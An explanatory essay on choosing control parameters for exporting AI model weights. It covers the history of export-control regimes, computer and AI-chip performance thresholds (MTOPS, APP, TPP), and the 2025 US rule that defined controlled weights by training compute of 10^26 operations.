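# Choosing control parameters for AI model weights: training compute, parameter counts and evaluated capabilities

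## What is a control parameter, and what must one for model weights do?

Export controls are laws that require a seller to obtain a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information leave the country. Governments run most of them from a control list, a catalogue of the items that need a licence. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian buyers but can also help someone build weapons. The name of a dual-use item is rarely enough to decide whether it should need a licence, because a machine that mills car parts and one that mills parts for a nuclear weapon are both milling machines. The people who draft the lists therefore add a control parameter, which is a measurable property with a limit, such as a range in kilometres or an accuracy in micrometres. An item past the limit needs a licence, and an item short of it usually does not.

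Since 2025 governments have faced the same drafting problem for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The United States wrote a control on them in January 2025 and never enforced it. The three obvious candidates for the control parameter are the amount of computation used in training, the number of parameters in the model, and the results of tests of what the model can do. The choice among them depends on what a control parameter is supposed to achieve, and governments have decades of experience with that from the older lists.

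### Who keeps the lists

Groups of governments negotiate the main lists. Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes four such groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven supplier states formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, covers nuclear material and the equipment for making it. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), formed in 1987, covers missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement has the widest scope. It covers conventional arms and dual-use technology in general, so an entry on model weights would most naturally go on its lists. Its members founded it in 1996 to replace the committee through which Western states had restricted trade with the Eastern bloc during the cold war. The Australia Group covers chemical and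 biological weapons. At the end of 2022, Wassenaar had 42 participating states, the nuclear group 48 and the missile regime 35.

None of these bodies can oblige a company to do anything. They are informal groups that decide by consensus, and Brockmann stresses that their lists bind members politically but not legally. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* adds that Wassenaar rests on no treaty and has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. The lists gain legal force through national or EU law. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) gathers the entries of all four regimes into one annex to an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. An exporter in Munich who ships a listed machine without a licence breaks that regulation.

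Regime members can bring an agreed control into force at different times, so an identical item can need a licence in one country months before it needs one in another. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, which carries the changes that members agreed in December 2025, warns that the date of entry into effect may vary from state to state, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group gives the same warning about its own updates. Governments can also go further than the regime. SIPRI reports that after a Russian veto blocked several additions at Wassenaar, a growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on those items on their own authority. A control parameter for model weights could begin as one country's rule or as an agreed text, but most exporting countries would use the same number only if it were agreed.

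### Three entries with numbers and one without

The best-known control parameter is the missile regime's Category I threshold, which covers rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. Brockmann reports that members should meet any request to export one with an "unconditional strong presumption of denial". Systems that can reach 300 km, but not with that payload, fall into Category II, where governments decide case by case. The regime's founders chose 500 kg as about the least that a first-generation nuclear warhead would weigh, and 300 km as about the shortest distance over which such a weapon would matter strategically. Physics ties these thresholds to the danger, because a rocket well short of them cannot deliver the weapon the founders had in mind.

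They can also be gamed. A rocket can trade payload for range and vice versa, so a maker could advertise a rocket at 450 kg and 330 km, keeping it out of Category I on paper, even though it can carry 500 kg the full 300 km. The member governments anticipated this and agreed to consider the trade-off when they review an export, so that they judge a rocket by what it can do rather than by its advertised figures.

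Machine tools show how a single figure on a control list can depend on a detailed test procedure. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) are meant to control equipment that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive. For milling machines, the list's long-standing limit is a positioning accuracy better than 6 micrometres along any linear axis, less than a tenth of the width of a human hair. Accuracy is usually determined by a test in an international standard, ISO 230-2. ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2014) describes how to measure each axis directly, repeat the measurement at every position, calculate the accuracy from the spread of the results and estimate the uncertainty. Editions of the standard differ in how they calculate accuracy, which can give different figures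 for the same machine, so a list entry has to name the edition it relies on.

This causes exporters little trouble, because manufacturers and their customers already use the same standard for acceptance tests, so the number is on file before the export question comes up. A control parameter can be a test result as well as a simple physical quantity, provided that the test is public and settled and that industry runs it anyway.

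For encryption, the control parameter is the length of the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message. The main entry, 5A002, as reproduced on the website cur.at, applies to strength "in excess of 56 bits" for symmetric encryption, or the equivalent for other methods. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, and at 56 bits there are 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys, and for some years that length separated what intelligence services could break from what they could not. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Ordinary phones and web browsers now use 128 or 256 bits.

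So the number still stands, and an exporter can still check it in seconds, but it no longer sorts anything: practically every product with serious encryption is over the limit. The sorting has moved into the exemptions, above all a note that releases products on general sale to the public. NTI records that the Wassenaar members revised this note in 2012. An out-of-date control parameter does not have to disappear, then. It can survive as a formality while officials do the real work somewhere else in the text, at some cost in paperwork to everyone who has to show that an exemption applies. (The limits on computers aged faster still, and governments had to raise them repeatedly.)

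In December 2013, the members of Wassenaar agreed to control the tools that governments and private firms use to break into computers. These tools had no obvious quantity to measure, so the members defined them by function instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, proposed to adopt the agreed wording in American law, which covered systems, equipment and components specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with, intrusion software". Intrusion software meant, roughly, software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and then takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

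That description fits spyware, but it also fits much of the routine work of security professionals. A firm hired to test a bank's defences uses tools that evade those defences and run instructions from outside. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product will often write a small working attack to prove it, and when she emails that know-how to the company, she is exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Security companies and researchers made these points forcefully when the Bureau asked for comments, and in March 2016, according to NTI, the US government accepted that the members needed to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the members narrowed it, replacing the loose terms "operation" and "communication" with "command and control" and exempting vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. NTI lists a further update to the intrusion-software controls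 in December 2024.

The repair took four years. Attack and defence use the same techniques in this field, so even a careful description of a technique covers both. They differ in who is using the tool, on whose system and with whose permission, and none of these is a property of the software. An entry defined by function can track the danger more closely than any numerical threshold could, but every exporter has to interpret it, and the cautious ones will stop doing harmless things.

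### What there is to measure in a model

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token by passing the earlier ones through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps, over a huge quantity of text, until the predictions are good. Model weights are the parameters' final values, saved as files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. The parameter count is the number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of the network, so its total parameter count exceeds the number active for any one token.

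A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers use for numbers with fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is measured in operations per second.

A standard approximation gives training compute from two figures, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. It then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much, 4N, because at each layer the computer has to calculate how the error depends on that layer's weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. That makes 6N operations per token, and over D tokens:

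C ≈ 6ND

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula ignores the operations that relate tokens to one another, which grow in number with the length of the text the model takes in at once. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, not the total. The formula also covers only a single pass of ordinary training. Developers now add later stages in which the model generates text and learns from the results, and those operations need to be counted separately. These details matter little for sorting models by powers of ten, but they matter a good deal to a company whose model is at 95% of a legal limit, so a rule would have to state which operations count.

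Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, N, but can't tell from the files how many training tokens to enter in the formula. If the developer had trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, the training compute would have been 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, fifteen times less, and the files would have had exactly the same size and format. A customs officer with the files on a drive therefore can't distinguish the two cases without information such as the developer's training records.

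### What makes weights unusual

Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identifies three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls: that governments can know whom to direct the controls against, control the transfer of the technology, and define the items. Model weights make the last two assumptions harder to sustain.

Transfer is the more familiar difficulty. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox and takes about nineteen minutes to send at one gigabit per second. The sender keeps the original, and the recipient can make as many further copies as it likes. The lists have covered software and technical data for decades, and Brockmann notes that the Australia Group's licensing and enforcement experts spent part of their 2022 meeting on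 "intangible technology transfers", the regimes' term for exports by email, download or conversation. But a wrongly licensed machine tool is a single machine that will eventually need spare parts from its maker, while weights need no parts and no government can recall the copies. If a control parameter fails to cover a dangerous model for six months, correcting it may come too late to control that model.

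Model weights are harder to define for control purposes than other software. An analyst can find an encryption program's key length in its documentation, and can work out what an intrusion tool does by reading its code, even if its purpose is disputed. But nobody can tell by looking at 70 billion numbers whether a model can find a security flaw or plan a chemical synthesis. The only way to learn this is to run the model and test it, and the result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and running time that the testers use. A buyer who uses more of these than the testers did may get more capability from the model, as if a missile's range could increase after delivery.

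### Six criteria

The Wassenaar members adopted a written standard for choosing dual-use items in 1994 and amended it in 2004 and 2005 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018). A listed item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. The members also consider whether the item is available outside their group, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already controls it. The last consideration has little relevance to model weights. The rest of the standard, together with the record of the entries above and the way lists change, yields six criteria for a control parameter.

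- The exporter can measure it before export. This is half of what a clear and objective specification means in practice. The person who decides whether a shipment needs a licence is first of all an employee of the exporting firm, often under time pressure, and she needs an answer that does not depend on her reading of a phrase like "specially designed". With weights there is a complication, because the exporter may not be the developer. A company that downloaded somebody else's model and adapted it can count the parameters but may have no idea of the original training compute.

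- An official can check it. A limit that rests on the exporter's word burdens honest firms and barely slows the others. An inspector can rerun an accuracy test on a milling machine. For training compute an inspector would need the developer's logs or the bills for its computing time, and for test results either a trusted report or the staff and hardware to repeat the tests.

- It tracks the danger. Physics does this for the missile figures. Nothing of the sort connects training compute, or the number of parameters, to what a model can do for an attacker. The connection is statistical, and someone has to demonstrate it with data, including how many harmless models a given limit would catch and how many dangerous ones it would let through.

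- It is hard to design around. A control that manufacturers can satisfy by changing the number and keeping the performance is not an effective one. The missile regime had to deal with the exchange of payload for range, and the formula for training compute contains a similar exchange: half the parameters and twice the tokens give the same C. A developer facing a limit on only one of those quantities has an obvious way out.

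- It leaves out what is available elsewhere. If foreign buyers can get a comparable model from outside the control, the licence requirement costs the exporter a sale and denies the buyer nothing. For models this condition, foreign availability, has an unusually sharp form, because developers in several countries release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download free of charge. No property of a model can meet this criterion by itself. Whether 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is a sensible place for a limit depends on what other people have published, so somebody has to keep looking.

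- It stays valid between revisions. The Wassenaar selection standard has no such requirement, but the procedure makes one necessary: the members revise the lists once a year, by consensus, and national law follows at its own pace. The 56-bit limit has outlived its usefulness by a couple of decades without doing terrible harm, mainly because an exemption took over the sorting. A limit on model weights would have to hold for at least a year, in a field where developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute.

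## What happened to the numerical limits on computers and AI chips?

Export limits on computers are the longest test of that last criterion. Governments restricted exports of computers above a certain calculating speed because fast computers can be used to simulate nuclear explosions, design aircraft and manage a battlefield. Ordinary office computers later exceeded that limit and several of its replacements. The United States raised its main limit from 195 to 190,000 in the same unit between 1992 and 2002, then stopped using that unit in 2006. Its limits on AI chips have followed a similar pattern since 2022, with more frequent changes over a shorter period.

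### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The original measure was composite theoretical performance, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter worked it out from the design, without switching the computer on. She took the fastest rate R at which each processor could do arithmetic and adjusted it for the length of the numbers it handled:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

WL is the length in bits, so a 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as a half. She then added up the processors. In a machine whose processors share memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others at 75%, so four processors of 1,000 MTOPS make a computer of 3,250 MTOPS. If the processors are linked only by data channels, the weights can be much lower, depending on the number of processors and the speed of the channels.

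In 1996 the US government sorted destinations into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could send practically nothing to tier 4, which included states such as Iran and North Korea. Most of the arguments were about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists the dates of most of the changes made up to 2002.

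| Date | Limit | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Exports in general |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers |
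| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, in force from March | Tier 3, all buyers |
| December 2003 | 190,000 MTOPS | The list entry itself, until then at 28,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | The list entry, under a new formula |
| Early 2020s | 70 weighted teraflops | The list entry |

From January 1996 to January 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every fifteen months. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

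The table simplifies the history, because several limits were in force at once. The 2002 figure of 190,000 was the ceiling of a licence exception, a standing permission to ship an item that the list still covers. The list entry was raised to the same level only in December 2003, when, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), the United States adopted a change that the Wassenaar members had agreed a year before. Exporters also had to notify the government before making sales above a separate threshold, and Congress had attached a waiting period to any change in that threshold. A notice in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official gazette, raised the notification threshold from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS from February 2001. The licensing limit had risen to 28,000 the previous August, so for six months companies had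 to give notice of sales that no longer needed a licence.

Officials lost track of some of these numbers. When they rewrote the computer rules in 2006, they found a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on how to process applications. It dated from the mid-1990s, and they had forgotten to change it each time they raised the main limit.

### Why the limits kept rising

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) supplied the reasoning for the 1996 increase. The study, carried out at Stanford University for the Commerce and Defense Departments, examined which computers a government could still control. It considered six factors: a machine's power, how easily its owner could upgrade it, its size, how many had been sold, whether the makers sold directly or through dealers, and the price of the cheapest version. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged a model uncontrollable once it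 had been on open sale for two years, partly because owners were by then replacing it and the maker no longer knew where the old machines went. They estimated that computers of up to 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable in 1995 and expected that level to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many applications in US national security programmes ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. A limit was useful only if it fell between the performance anyone could buy and the performance the important applications needed.

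Three years later, the same group returned to the question in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998). They set out three premises on which any such control depends: some problems of great importance to national security must require fast computers, some countries of concern must be able to pursue those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. They found plenty of military applications, but fewer and fewer for which all three premises clearly held, and judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

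The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, criticized the 1995 study in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO objected that the Stanford team had called computers uncontrollable without empirical evidence, and had set its thresholds so loosely that tracking could become difficult at 200 units or at several thousand. The team had also not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers, although that was part of its commission. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the data. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study had found that computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled.

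GAO then checked foreign availability itself. Five foreign companies competed with American makers: three in Japan, one in Germany and one in the United Kingdom. Only the German company was known to have sold to tier 3 countries, though one Japanese company did not supply usable figures. All three governments had controls like the American ones. On that evidence, computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to tier 3 countries from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

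Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had connected ordinary computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 limit that the President had just announced. The components were on general sale, and none exceeded the limit on its own. One cluster illustrated in the report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, said that the expertise to build clusters existed worldwide, but that running one was harder than building it because, without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

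GAO's findings were consistent. In 1998 it counted finished machines from foreign makers and found few, but the count did not cover what a competent laboratory could assemble from parts that nobody controlled. A capability can be available abroad long before a finished product is, so a licensing office that monitors rival products will notice it late.

Computers still had important military uses after they became widely available, however. The F-22 fighter was designed on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and a 1998 Department of Energy study indicated that India and Pakistan could make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their nuclear programmes now that they had data from their tests in May of that year. The limits went up because a limit on widely sold machines restrained American exporters and hardly anyone else. GAO complained more than once that the government had justified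 the increases by what was on sale, without working out how the newly released machines would help a foreign weapons programme. The government's approach is defensible, since a licence requirement that denies the buyer nothing has little benefit, and the number of computer licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. But it made the limits follow the market, so they were only loosely related to the danger.

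Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, all recommended dropping MTOPS, but agreeing on a replacement was harder. One suggestion was to count processors, but GAO found that the industry had no single definition of a processor. Defenders of MTOPS argued that it at least gave officials and companies a common scale, and that an imperfect measure was better than none. Mostly because of that argument, MTOPS remained in use for another five years.

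### The new formula of 2006

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought into American law a measure that the Wassenaar members had agreed in December 2005. Officials had two main complaints about the old measure. It counted operations on short numbers, which every cheap processor by then performed in bulk for sound and video, and this could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by a factor of two. It also rated a collection of cheap processors as equal to a vector supercomputer, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole column of numbers at once. Vector machines were rarer, and officials considered them much more useful for national security work.

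Adjusted peak performance (APP) deals with both complaints:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. A processor that runs at 3 gigahertz and completes four such operations per cycle has an R of 12 billion per second, or 0.012 teraflops. A non-vector processor with that R contributes 0.0036 WT, so a computer needs 209 of them to exceed the limit of 0.75 WT. A vector processor with the same R contributes 0.0108 WT, so 70 are enough. The weights came from benchmark results and an analysis of applications, and the Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 "a rough approximation" of how the two kinds of machine compared in practice.

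The new formula also stopped trying to control clusters. An exporter does not add together processors that are connected by a local network or by any link implemented in software, so a room full of desktop computers has no combined figure, however fast it is. When officials chose 0.75 WT, they pointed to the clusters that Chinese institutions had already built from commodity parts and entered in the Top500 ranking of the world's fastest computers. The limit still covered the expensive, specially ordered machines that a handful of companies made. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concludes that the President's report to Congress did not fully address what the law required, as GAO had also concluded about earlier increases.

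The limit still had to be raised under the better formula. By the early 2020s it had reached 70 WT, about 93 times its 2006 level. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can do up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or about 20 WT even at the lower weight. A single chip thus has about 27 times the performance that defined a supercomputer under the 2006 limit.

The formula also counts only arithmetic on long numbers, a weakness that took longer to appear. A processor that cannot do such arithmetic has a rate of zero. Officials had good reason for this choice in 2006, because weapons simulations need the precision, and they wrote that counting short operations brought "no offsetting benefit to national security". But neural networks work with less precise arithmetic, and developers train them mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. When the United States decided in 2022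 to restrict AI chips, its existing measure of computing power left out most of the arithmetic used for AI, so the Bureau had to devise another.

### The chips built for a 600 GB/s limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) dates the first controls on advanced computing chips to an interim rule of 7 October 2022. Under that rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. Its processing rate, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be 4,800 or more, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions.

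The reasoning behind the second condition was sensible. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and slow links leave the processors idle. A chip for a single workstation does not need such fast links. By requiring both conditions, the Bureau could hope to cover the chips meant for big training clusters without restricting the rest of the market.

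Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, narrowly met both conditions, with a processing figure of 4,992 and links running at exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It was an A100 with the same processing rate but links of 400 GB/s. Nvidia followed in 2023 with the H800, an H100 whose links were cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both were legal, and Chinese companies bought them in large numbers.

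The slower links did not stop the buyers from training large models, though how much they hindered the work is debatable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported at the end of 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. To compensate for the slower links, its engineers wrote software that moved data between chips while the chips were calculating, and gave up part of each chip's processing capacity to manage the traffic. The limit restricted the speed of the links, which software could most easily make up for, and left the chips' calculating power untouched.

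### TPP and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the interconnect condition and rebuilt the entry around two quantities. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is the old processing figure with a more exact definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result. The exporter must also use the rate for ordinary matrices, not the doubled rate that manufacturers advertise for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

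Multiplying operations per second by bit length stops a designer from lowering a chip's TPP by changing the number format. An A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is 4,992 either way.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those made with the three-dimensional transistors that all advanced factories now use. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with either a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92.

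| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 989 |
| TPP | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 4,992 / 826 = 6.04 | 15,824 / 814 = 19.4 |
| TPP of 4,800 or more? | Yes, by 4% | Yes, 3.3 times over |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more? | Yes, density by 2% | Yes, density 3.3 times over |

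The A100 is just over the line on both measures, and it is hard to believe that this is a coincidence. The Bureau seems to have taken the product it was worried about and set the figures slightly below it. (The A800 and H800 have the same processing rates and chip areas as their parent models, so they came under control at once.)

The density limit is meant to stop a company from avoiding the TPP limit by making smaller chips and selling more of them for the buyer to combine. The Bureau wanted to fix the problem that had undermined MTOPS, which was that powerful systems could be assembled from weak components. Dividing a chip reduces its TPP and its area in the same proportion, so its density does not change. If Nvidia cut the A100 design into three equal parts, each would have a TPP of 1,664, an area of about 275 mm² and the same density as before, 6.04, so all three would still be controlled.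 Four equal parts would each have a TPP of 1,248 and would not be controlled, although a cluster built from them would need many more connections and cost more to run.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell outside this rule too. A lower tier of the entry covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, below the first pair's TPP threshold, and a density of 2.9, below the second pair's density threshold. It also had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often determines how quickly a finished model produces answers, and neither TPP nor density includes it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, in a letter that referred to the chip's memory and interconnect speeds. The government allowed sales again that summer.

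Policy can change while the numerical limits stay the same, because the limits determine who must apply for a license, not how officials decide applications. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### Counting a data centre instead of a chip

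All these limits apply to hardware that crosses a border, and a customer in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia without moving them. In November 2026 the Bureau extended the control to that arrangement, in the same rule that removed the control on model weights. According to the National Law Review (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, from the technology news site TechCrunch, that the group comprises China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, and that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is consistent with the 15,824 TPP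 of each chip, since 12,000,000 divided by 15,824 is about 758.

At 16 bits, the limit of 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations a second. Large training runs typically achieve well under half of the peak. At 40%, a customer just inside the limit would get 3 × 10^17 operations a second and would need about eight months to train the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP model from the previous section. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same TPP allows twice as many operations a second, and the time could fall towards four months. The limit slows customers down and makes the largest runs impractical, but it doesn't cap training compute, because a customer can always train for longer.

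An earlier rule also used an aggregate limit. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. That exception counted chips shipped, while the new limit counts computing provided to a certain class of customer, which cannot be determined from a data sheet.

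The drafters evidently considered that customers might split their computing across sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the 12 million can be reached at one site or across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them work as a single pool. In 2006 governments had stopped adding up processors joined by an ordinary network, but now the United States was adding up whole data centers. A customer could presumably still rent smaller amounts from several operators whose sites have no such link. That would work poorly for training one large model but well for running many copies of a finished one.

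Because of this reach, the exporter can no longer determine the answer alone. She needs records from the data centre showing who its customers are and who owns those customers. If the centre will not supply enough information, that is a warning sign she must resolve before shipping. A chip's status can also change after delivery. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer two years later and goes over 12 million TPP, the chips already in its racks need a new authorisation.

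### Two dimensions at once: quantum computers

In September 2024 the United States added an entry for quantum computers, one of several items that like-minded governments adopted in parallel when the Wassenaar members could not agree. These machines calculate with qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. More qubits allow a machine to handle larger problems, but each operation can introduce an error, and a large machine that makes many errors is of little use. The entry therefore combines the number of qubits with the error rate.

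The count includes only physical qubits that are working, connected and under full control. The error rate is the average for one standard operation on two qubits, the controlled-NOT gate. A computer with 34 to 99 qubits is on the list if its error rate is 0.01% or lower. This limit rises to 0.1% from 100 qubits, 0.2% from 200, and in further steps to 0.6% for 1,100 to 1,999 qubits, so larger computers are listed even if they make more errors. From 2,000 qubits, a computer is on the list whatever its error rate. An error rate of 0.01% means one error in about 10,000 operations, and 0.6% means one in about 170.

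This design is better than the 2022 chip rule, which also had two conditions but let a maker avoid control by weakening one property and keeping all of the other. Here, a less accurate machine is still controlled if it has enough qubits to compensate. The missile regime treats payload and range similarly, but it leaves the trade-off to officials, while this rule states it in the text. The steps in the table do create odd cutoffs, so that at an error rate of 0.05%, a computer with 100 qubits needs a licence but one with 99 does not. Writing such a table also requires knowing how the two quantities trade off, which for qubits is at least roughly a matter of physics.

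The error rate is also the only parameter in this history that an engineer has to measure by running the machine. It varies between pairs of qubits and from day to day with calibration. That makes it a closer precedent for model weights than MTOPS or TPP.

### What carries over to weights

Some of these problems will recur whatever number governments choose for model weights. Any fixed limit will become outdated, and officials will come under pressure to raise it to match whatever is freely available, even if the models this frees from control are as useful to an attacker as ever. Developers will design models to stay just under the limit. Nvidia did this in about a month, even though it had to modify a physical product. A limit that ignores combinations will also miss capability that people assemble from uncontrolled parts, and models are at least as well suited to this as desktop computers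 were.

Measures of AI models lack the convenience of the hardware measures. MTOPS, APP and TPP are all theoretical peaks, which the designer knows before the factory makes the first chip and which anyone can recalculate from the specification. They are also upper bounds. Better software may bring a buyer closer to the peak but will not exceed it by much, so a government that limits the peak also limits the most that the chip can do in a second. A model's training compute is just as definite, but it does not limit what the model can do. Testing the model's capability gives only a lower bound, since a buyer may elicit more than the testers did.

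The difference matters most after export. By the 1990s, owners could add processor boards to some computers without the maker's help or knowledge, so a machine could leave the country under the limit and later far exceed it. GAO asked the agencies for evidence that this had happened to American exports in breach of the rules, and they had none. Officials could still guard against it by judging each computer at the highest performance it could ever be expanded to. For a machine with a known number of slots, that figure is in the manual. Nobody has a method for calculating the equivalent figure for a set of weights, which is the highest level of capability a new owner could get from them.

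## How did the United States define controlled model weights in 2025?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined controlled model weights by training compute. In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the American control list. Most of the rule was about chips, and 4E091 and its notes took up about one page. The entry covered the parameters of any AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", unless one of two notes exempted them.

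That is about 16 times the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter model in the first section. About 29,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate would take 100 days to perform that many operations.

Sending such weights to any other country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for the United States' 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and denial for everyone else. Most applications from the partners were unnecessary because a licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country receive the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if they stored them under specified security measures. The control also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if its data centre ran on chips subject to American rules.

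BIS did not restrict remote use. A customer in Brazil could send questions to a controlled model over the internet, but could not have a copy of its weights. BIS argued that someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers build into a model, such as training it to refuse to help with a chemical weapon.

### What counted as an operation

The technical notes define operations as the mathematical operations of pre-training and all later training, including fine-tuning. Their worked example arrives at 6ND, the formula from the first section, and so gives it legal force. A developer had to count operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", which seems to mean counting only those that the mathematics requires. If a developer saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice, the repeats presumably did not count.

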